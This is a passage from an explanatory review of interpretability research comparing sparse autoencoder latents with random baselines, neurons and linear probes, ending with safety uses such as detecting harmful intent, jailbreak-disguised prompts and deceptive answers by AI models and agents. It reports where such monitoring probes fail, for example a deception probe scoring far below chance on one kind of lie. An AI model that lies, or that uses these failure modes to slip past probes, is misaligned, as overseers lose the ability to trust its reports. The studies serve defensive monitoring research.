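Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with ones in which random numbers replaced some of the parameters normally learned in training. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents and took the residual stream at layer 12 as input.

In the Frozen Decoder design, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value. Training still affects when a latent fires, but not the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the Frozen Encoder design, the encoder directions stay random instead, and training sets only each latent's threshold and decoder direction.

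The Soft-Frozen Decoder design lets decoder directions move a little. After each training step, the code pulls back any direction whose cosine with its starting value has dropped below 0.8. The idea came from an ordinary JumpReLU run, which reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training and finished at 0.86. At the 5% mark most decoder directions had hardly moved, so small adjustments to random directions seemed to account for most of the final explained variance.

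Using a latent's label to predict whether it would fire gave an accuracy of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Some baseline latents had labels describing abstract categories, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three random seeds. The causal editing results are from the RAVEL test in SAEBench.

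| Design | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline did well on everything. The paper's summary concludes that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but the two baseline scores it cites come from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing, while trained autoencoders scored 0.72 on both.

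The scores also look closer than they are, because both scales effectively start at about 0.5. A probe that guesses is right half the time. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the Frozen Decoder has 87% of the trained autoencoder's probing score but only a quarter of its editing score. In the two other layers tested, one in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B, every autoencoder scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing, so those results can't distinguish good latents from bad ones.

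In the table, a random decoder does limited harm to probing because probing depends only on when a latent fires. The random decoder does worst on editing, which works through the decoder directions. Random encoders hurt labels the most, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had a label accuracy above 0.7.

Even so, 0.64 is a good probing score for latents that read random directions. Much of it probably comes from picking the best latent for each concept. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction, more than four times the typical size. A single-latent probing score therefore rises with the number of latents, even if their directions are random.

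The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most successful baseline, but it is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature. Let r be the latent's random starting direction and f a feature direction perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine of 0.8 with r, which satisfies the limit, and a cosine of 0.6 with f. Almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to r in 2,304 dimensions, so training can move each latent's decoder direction this far towards almost any feature. The latent's encoder row isn't constrained, so it can detect that feature exactly.

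A tighter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen feature. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69, single-latent probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. The Soft-Frozen results show that latents can score well with inaccurate directions, but not that random directions are enough.

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons with several seeds, across different layers, designs and models. Full training gave significantly better results for reconstruction in all 30, for single-latent probing in 21 and for editing in 20. More training might widen these gaps, since 500 million tokens is a short run, especially for JumpReLU.

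Even with these objections, many things besides correct features can raise the usual scores. In the 2023 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, random directions looked much worse than latents, at least in early layers, but they were used as they were, with nothing trained around them. The baseline is much harder to beat when the rest of an autoencoder can adapt to its random parts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data. On GPT-2 small, that would add a few hours of computing.

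### Language models with random weights

A language model that has never learned anything is another useful baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several scrambled versions of them:

- the model as it was at the start of training, before it had read any text;
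- a version with new random weights, scaled to match the trained ones, in every part of the model;
- a version with new random weights everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word looked different every time.

For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 latents, then used each label to judge which tokens in new examples that latent fired on. In Pythia-6.9B, the AUCs for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised models, so it would be hard to tell them apart from these scores alone.

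The scores matched less closely in small models. In Pythia-70M, latents from the randomised versions scored clearly lower than those from the trained one. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A beginner working on a very small model therefore has somewhat better reason to trust a high average score than someone working on a large one.

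Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If all the activation falls on one token, the entropy is zero, and if it is spread evenly over eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and didn't rise, so most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

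An autoencoder can easily learn single-token latents from a random model, because even random layers leave much of each token's starting vector in the residual stream. The word "Dawn", for example, leaves a recognisable trace wherever it appears, and a latent for that trace will score almost perfectly with the label "the word 'Dawn'". The control removes the trace, so its labels fail.

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for why sparse, readable structure survives in a random network. Text may already have this structure. A vocabulary contains far more tokens than the model has dimensions, and each token is rare, so the token vectors overlap much as features in superposition would. Random layers would then only have to preserve the structure. Alternatively, random layers may add sparse structure of their own, even to inputs that have none. Toy models make both explanations plausible,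 and Heap and colleagues don't choose between them. An earlier study of chess models found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts such as a fork need not be rare, so the input has less sparse structure for a random network to preserve.

These results weaken some interpretations of a latent more than others. Latent 7470 in GPT-2 small detects "Dawn", which alone wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned anything. But it also promotes "guard" and "star", which continue names from a video game, and a model with random weights couldn't have learned those continuations. A latent that responds to a theme across many different words is also better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word. It is therefore worth checking how a latent affects predictions and which tokens it responds to before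 checking its label's score.

### Circuits built from neurons

Neurons are the most natural baseline for an autoencoder on an MLP layer, since they come with the model and need no extra training. They did badly against latents in the one-layer model of 2023. Several later comparisons, however, mistakenly represented neurons by the coordinates of what the layer adds to the residual stream, which have no special meaning.

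Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the real neurons. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. The latents came from a public collection with eight latents per dimension. The main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is", sometimes with other nouns in between. They estimated each unit's effect on the choice from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the units with the largest effects, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

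To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Suppose the right verb normally scores 5 points higher than the wrong one, but only 1 point higher when every unit is at its average. If the lead is 4.6 points with only the circuit intact, the circuit preserves 3.6 of the 4 points above that baseline, a faithfulness of 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the preference.

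Circuits made from real neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from the MLP layer's output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made from latents when Arora and colleagues estimated effects with integrated gradients, a common method that averages slopes between two inputs. This difference disappeared with RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Experiments on Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

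The second task required two steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model had to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, while changing the "state" group didn't alter its top answer. On most of the set's 50 questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

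Tracing circuits with neurons leaves no reconstruction error to explain and doesn't require a new autoencoder for each stage of a model's training. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits, though small, still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas example, the readable picture comes from fewer than a tenth of the neurons found, chosen because their descriptions made sense. The result gives more reason to doubt that autoencoders are necessary for tracing circuits than to believe that most neurons have clear meanings.

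### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In a long essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire made the bolder claim that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are the right units to study. Cammarata had helped build the case for polysemantic neurons as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

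The essay reinterprets that neuron as a detector of V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen from an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter because the description "cats and cars" wouldn't have predicted them. A revision of 30 October, described in HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, adds that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

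Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing arises in a similar way, through what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and picks up related ones during training. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes another example, a neuron that fired on "pr", on web addresses in base64 and on some Bengali. The addresses, once decoded, and the Bengali, once translated, also involved "pr".

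Some polysemantic neurons may also have resulted from older architectures. Cammarata and others had found almost no easily interpreted neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

In 2023, a project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. The estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer and larger model, is that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

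These figures don't show progress from 1.7% to 70% to 90%, and Mowshowitz also warns against comparing the first with the last. The 1.7% reflects what the automated tools of 2023 could label. The 70% reflects Cammarata's judgement, made with the help of much better AI tools, of whether a neuron has one main meaning. With a sample of 500, the random error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the uncertainty lies mainly in the judgement.

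The Qwen3 figure is for a different model and counts poles rather than neurons. In Qwen3's MLP layers, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. A neuron can therefore respond to two unrelated things even if each of its poles responds to only one. If 90% of poles responded to only one thing, independently of each other, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles, and many of those neurons would still respond to two unrelated things.

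According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected, among other things, that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The meanings of the "iy" neuron have a common history, which counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together. But someone who sees it fire still can't tell whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself", and this ambiguity was the original practical complaint about polysemantic neurons.

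Nanda also objects that even if researchers can make sense of part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The same worry applies to latents, since a clear label for each one doesn't show what they do in combination.

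A determined observer with a capable AI assistant can find a theme in almost anything, so the 70% and 90% figures need the same kind of baseline that autoencoders do. One could mix the examples of two unrelated neurons, present them as a single neuron, and count how often the same procedure finds "one main job". If it rarely does, the figures would be much more convincing. IBTimes UK describes the language-model audit as preliminary and says a technical paper is still to come.

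Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so the small models beginners use, such as GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, should be among the hardest cases. The essay's argument also doesn't help with the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. In an MLP layer, though, the neurons are already there to compare against. Before crediting an autoencoder with finding a latent for French, a beginner can check whether one of GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons in the same layer detects French just as well.

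## Latents against linear probes on 113 classification tasks

Comparing a latent with a neuron requires labelled text, which can also be used to train a linear probe on the whole activation. With few labels, the probe can easily overfit. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so some direction will perfectly separate ten training examples however they are labelled. Most such directions have nothing to do with the labelled property and will fail on new text.

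Latents could reduce this risk if they match the concepts people want to detect. Suppose five of the ten texts are in French, and a typical latent fires on 2% of texts. The chance that it fires on exactly the five French texts by luck is 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵, or about 3 in a billion. Even among 16,384 latents, such a match is very unlikely to occur by luck, so a latent that fires this way probably responds to something the five texts share. A classifier restricted to a few latents should therefore need fewer examples and be less affected by a few wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this hypothesis in 2025 on 113 classification tasks.

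### Building a sparse probe

A sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use only k latents. The recipe has four steps:

1. Run the language model on each training text and record the activation at the last token.
2. Pass the activation through the autoencoder's encoder to get the latents' values.
3. For each latent, compare the mean value on positive examples with the mean on negative ones, and keep the k latents with the largest difference in either direction.
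4. Fit a logistic regression to those k values. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. An L1 penalty pushes the less useful weights to zero.

The ranking rule favours latents with large values. Suppose latent A averages 40 on positive examples and 34 on negative ones but varies by 20 from text to text, while latent B averages 3 and 0 and hardly varies. The rule ranks A higher, although B separates the classes far better. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) points out this problem and reports that Kantamneni and colleagues got better results by correcting for scale when k was below 32, but found the simple rule sufficient for larger k. The 16-latent probes in the main experiments may therefore have been slightly weaker than they would have been with the correction.

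### Adding sparse probes to ordinary methods

Each of the 113 tasks has two possible answers. The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a place is in Manhattan, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the ordinary methods worked best, and up to 1,024 training examples per task.

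Kantamneni and colleagues trained five ordinary methods on the raw activations, trying ten settings for each:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the activation's main PCA components;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training activations;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Logistic regression most often gave the best results.

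The sparse probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope autoencoders with widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million. Width hardly mattered, but a higher L0 gave better probes, so the researchers took the autoencoder with the highest L0 at each width, which was 408 at the smallest width. These autoencoders were also among the hardest to read token by token, because a high L0 means that many latents are active on each token.

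The main test measured whether adding sparse probes to the five ordinary methods improved results. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data kept out of training, then recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with the ordinary methods alone and once with sparse probes added.

Adding a method can lower the final test score when the researcher chooses between methods by validation score. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while a sparse probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The researcher picks the sparse probe for its higher validation AUC and ends up with a test AUC of 0.87, instead of the 0.89 from logistic regression. If the researcher chose by test score, adding a method could never lower the result, and a sparse probe that did well on the test data by chance would look like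 an improvement.

With ample data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Using sparse probes on those 14 slightly lowered the average test AUC, and results on the other 99 did not change. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit here, because assumptions about which directions matter help little when the training set is large and balanced.

The test is slightly biased against latents, because it included several sparse probes and any of them could score best on validation data by luck. But the ordinary methods also did better when Kantamneni and colleagues compared test scores without the validation step.

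### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

If the hypothesis is right, the advantage should be largest when training data are scarce, so the researchers varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024. At the smallest sizes, most methods had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke ties in favour of sparse probes and so usually chose them, but the average test AUC still didn't rise. One likely reason is that the ordinary probe already has an L2 penalty, on the squares of its weights. By favouring small weights, this penalty discourages many of the directions that separate a few examples by accident.

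Adding sparse probes also brought no average gain when classes were unbalanced. Sparse probes did have the best validation scores more often when the share of positive examples was near either end of the 5% to 95% range tested.

To test label noise, the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels also make validation scores unreliable, so the researchers directly compared logistic regression on the activations with one sparse probe of 128 latents. The sparse probe won on some tasks, but it didn't win on average at any noise level and did poorly as the noise increased, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

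Kantamneni and colleagues repeated all these tests on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, using an autoencoder with an L0 of 55. Sparse probes did clearly better on a few tasks, but again gave no overall improvement.

In some cases, only the positive examples are scarce. Someone watching for rare misbehaviour might have three examples and thousands of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this with spam detection on Gemma-2-9B, using one to ten spam emails. Training with 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of the same number as the spam emails, raised the AUC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. The gain shrank to 0.012 when they tested the probes on text messages. In the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, so a beginner working on a small model may need more.

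For the last condition, a change in the kind of text, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight ordinary datasets and tested each on 300 altered examples. Three test sets were in another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two were deliberately extreme versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment. The sparse probe often did worse than logistic regression, though an autoencoder with a higher L0 might have narrowed the gap. The one used had an L0 of only 114 and was chosen because its latents had labels on Neuronpedia.

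The labels helped the researchers look for the cause. For three of the tasks, they had OpenAI's o1 rank the probe's eight latents by how relevant their labels seemed, then removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on the altered text by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. The shift had lowered the AUC by much more than that, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The relevant ones also failed on the new text, as the "living room" latent did in French. The labels were also an imperfect guide. On that task, o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the translated text.

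### Pooling over tokens

Two earlier studies had favoured latents. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) describes preliminary work at Anthropic on separating harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, classifiers built on latents did as well as or slightly better than those built on raw activations. When the researchers translated the prompts into other languages or encoded them in formats such as base64, the classifier built on latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one built on raw activations. On prompts written by people, classifiers built on raw activations did better.

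The Anthropic team also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone. It did about as well as the one trained on latents, so the part of the activation that the latents miss still contains much of the relevant information. The team suspected that L1 shrinkage leaves part of each feature in the error.

The Anthropic classifiers used the whole prompt, unlike those in the later study. A latent that fires on an informative word early in a prompt may be inactive at the last token. Max-pooling preserves the earlier activation by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On the synthetic prompts, latents beat raw activations only with max-pooling.

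The researchers also max-pooled the raw activations by taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens, but this is a poor baseline because it mixes coordinates from different tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), and the direction for the property is (0.6, −0.8). The dot products are 2.6 and −4.4, so the property is present at the first token. The pooled vector is (3, 4), and its dot product with the direction is −1.4, so the property no longer appears to be present. A latent avoids this problem because the encoder computes the dot product before the pooling.

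Attention pooling is a better way to use all the tokens of a raw activation. The probe learns two vectors, q and v. The dot product of q with each token's activation determines how much weight the token gets, and the weights add up to 1. The dot product with v measures the property, and the probe's score is the weighted average of these measurements:

score = Σ softmax(q·xₜ) (v·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and softmax turns the dot products into weights. If q and v both equal (0.6, −0.8) in the example, the first token gets 99.9% of the weight and the score is 2.59, so the score preserves the signal.

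Kantamneni and colleagues compared these methods on a random selection of 60 tasks, with 128 latents per sparse probe.

| Sparse probe | Ordinary probes | Tasks on which the sparse probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side used the kind of pooling that scored best on validation. Pooled latents lost more than half of their apparent advantage once the ordinary probes could also read the whole text. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so some of the 60 tasks may be missing from the count, and the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% probably comes from only about five tasks.

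This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement with the Anthropic study. The sparse probes still did better on a few tasks, and the biological-weapons task may be another such task. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check, because they had no access to the data. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had also trained their autoencoders on extra biology text. They called raw activations a strong baseline and suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

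The other favourable study has a similar weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They summed each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression on the results for every latent in the dictionary. The tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts, and toxic comments in several languages.

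The classifiers scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. They often beat both a word-count classifier and a probe on the raw activations, but that probe used only the last token, while the latents came from the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues replaced their own pooled latents with ones and zeros, the results got worse. This wasn't an exact replication, since they used max-pooling and kept only 128 latents.

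Two linear probes can give very different results on the same tasks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reuses some of the 113 tasks. The logistic regression from the earlier study had a median AUC of 0.944 on them, while a linear probe that the researchers trained with their own code reached only 0.814. Whether a sparse probe with an AUC of 0.90 beats the linear baseline therefore depends on which of the two is used. Some of the attention-based probes in the same comparison reached 0.969.

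### Results on smaller models

The main experiments used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, much larger than the ones beginners usually study. Only one part of the 2025 study used a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs for layer 12 of that model, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, each with about 16,000 latents. They averaged the AUC over the tasks and kept the best L0 for each design. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The comparison mainly measures progress between designs and doesn't establish whether adding sparse probes to the ordinary methods would help someone working on a small model.

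More recently, Delisle and Tan partly filled this gap by testing their narrow TopK autoencoders on four text-classification datasets covering sentiment, news topics, product reviews and emotions. They averaged each latent's values over the first 64 tokens of a text and chose the latents most informative about the label. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation |
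|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |

The full activation was always best, but on GPT-2 small, 100 latents came within about one percentage point of it. Someone who wants to see what a classifier relies on might accept that small loss. Twenty latents picked at random scored only about 48%, so the selected ones contain relevant information. Pooling mattered more than the choice between latents and activations. Using values from the last token only lowered the score of 20 latents on GPT-2 small from 75.1% to 63.5%.

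*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps on eight text-classification datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on TopK latents averaged 94.6% accuracy and probes on raw activations averaged 95.6%, with raw activations ahead on seven of the eight. On Pythia-70M, both kinds of probe averaged 92.2%.

The 113 tasks have since become a benchmark called sae-probes, now part of SAEBench. On a Gemma Scope autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average accuracy of 76.3% with one latent and 80.0% with five. A difference of 0.4 percentage points between two single-latent scores is meaningful, whereas SAEBench's older sparse-probing test, which uses only five datasets, requires a much larger difference. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the measures in the audit, though it still did not reliably separate variants of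 the same design. Korznikov and colleagues showed, using partly random autoencoders, that a high score doesn't establish that the latents match the model's features.

### Whether a better dictionary would help

Sparse probes could fail because the hypothesis is wrong or because current autoencoders learn the wrong directions. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Latents have sometimes helped outside text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025), latents beat a protein model's raw activations in 58% of comparisons with few training examples.

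Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the learned dictionary. They built artificial activations from known features and left some combinations of features out of the training data. For example, feature 1 might appear with feature 2 in training but with feature 3 in the test. A linear probe for feature 1 can then learn to treat feature 2 as evidence, and it fails on the new combination. When they used the true dictionary and a slow, step-by-step search for the active features, a classifier using the results was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features.

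They then had to learn the dictionary from the data. An older method, which alternates between searching for the active features and updating the dictionary, reached 92% accuracy with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of features, it no longer found the right directions and did worse than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size, and applying the older method's slow search to their dictionaries didn't help. On Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, only 0.2 percentage points above raw activations. But those datasets don't hold out any combinations of features for testing, so they don't test the case where a better dictionary should matter most.

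Linear probes can also do very well when features overlap, provided the test data resemble the training data. On the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The probes learned from more than a million labelled activations, while the autoencoder used no labels. A dictionary adds little to a probe trained on that many labels, so this result doesn't show what a correct dictionary would add when only ten are available.

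## Latents against simple baselines on safety tasks

Most of the 113 tasks involved everyday questions, such as whether an athlete plays basketball. Smith and colleagues made a similar comparison on recognising prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful, a task closer to AI safety. Their team at Google DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope and wanted to know whether to keep investing in autoencoders. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to reveal whether a model is deceiving people, they should already beat simpler tools at some useful task.

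### Detecting harmful intent

Each prompt's label depends on what the user wants, so a harmful request counts as harmful whether or not the model refuses it. Smith and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model, and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for out-of-distribution testing.

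They disguised some prompts in two ways. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, such as a role-play story meant to make the model comply. Other prompts contained an alarming text but only asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The out-of-distribution set used different disguises and prompt collections, including harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. A classifier that had only learned to detect violent words or one kind of story would do badly on that set.

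A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution.

Classifiers built on latents did worse. No single latent could separate even the training prompts. A sparse probe with about 20 latents could separate them, and it was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, for much the same reasons that motivated the 113-task study. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

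A sparse probe might fail simply because 20 latents are too few. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction doesn't have this limit. If w is the probe's direction, its score, apart from a constant, is

w·x̂ = w·b_dec + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where zᵢ is a latent's value and dᵢ its decoder direction. Every active latent can contribute to the sum. The table gives the AUC that this probe lost compared with one on the raw activations.

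| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A 0.048 drop in AUC is large for a probe this good. At an AUC of 0.999, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with about 49 at an AUC of 0.951.

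A probe can recognise a familiar harmful prompt from many clues, and the reconstruction preserves enough of them. But some of the information that identifies harmful intent under a new disguise seems to be in the reconstruction error. The reconstruction may instead preserve the right clue but weaken it, so that a probe trained on familiar prompts relies more on other clues. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, testing only on familiar prompts would have given almost no warning of the problem.

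Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of reasons for the sparse probes' poor transfer. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not help. The autoencoder may also have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental patterns may have their own latents, so a probe restricted to latents can still rely on those patterns.

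The study covers one concept in one model, and the linear probe performed so well that latents could at best have matched it. The probe also benefited from the autoencoder, because a latent for question marks had exposed a flaw in the data, which the researchers then fixed for both kinds of classifier.

### Detecting deception

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also compared the two methods in early 2025. According to Smith and colleagues, its linear probes detected deception better than probes on latents did.

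Linear probes for deception also have serious problems. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on kinds of lies that differed from the training examples. On Gemma-2-27B, probes on Gemma Scope latents did about as well as probes on raw activations. This is weak support for latents, because the raw-activation probes it tested on another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, were unreliable.

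In that model, a logistic regression probe on activations two thirds of the way through the model had an AUC of 0.84 when the model tried to convince the user of something false about itself, 0.56 when it hid that it knew the user's gender, and 0.13 when it denied knowing how to do something dangerous. The last result is far worse than guessing, since the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the dishonest one in 87% of pairs.

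The activations did contain usable information. Moustafa and colleagues also asked the model whether its last answer had been deceptive, and trained a separate probe for each kind of lie on the activations at that question. These probes had AUCs of at least 0.82, but a direction learned from one kind of lie could point the wrong way for another.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. When allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 neutral turns. Smith and colleagues also report AUCs, so their results don't show how many harmful prompts either method would catch with few false alarms.

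### Steering towards a concept

Steering means changing a model's activations to move its output towards a chosen concept, for example by amplifying a latent. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods at steering and detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of the autoencoders' own latents.

For detection, a linear probe had an average AUC of 0.940, while the latent whose label matched the concept had 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the latent instead raised the AUC to 0.917, which closed about nine tenths of the gap. The dictionaries therefore usually had a good detector for the concept, but the latents' labels pointed to the wrong one.

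To measure steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.165 for latents and 0.098 for linear probes.

Linear probes were therefore better than latents at detection but worse at steering. An earlier example with two overlapping features helps explain this, because it shows that a direction that detects a feature well can have unwanted effects when a researcher steers with it. If the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the row (1, −0.75) detects the first without interference from the second. But adding that row to an activation increases the first feature by 1.56 and reduces the second by 0.94.

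Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated autoencoders. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's firing predicted the tag. They filtered out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs from each site. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them.

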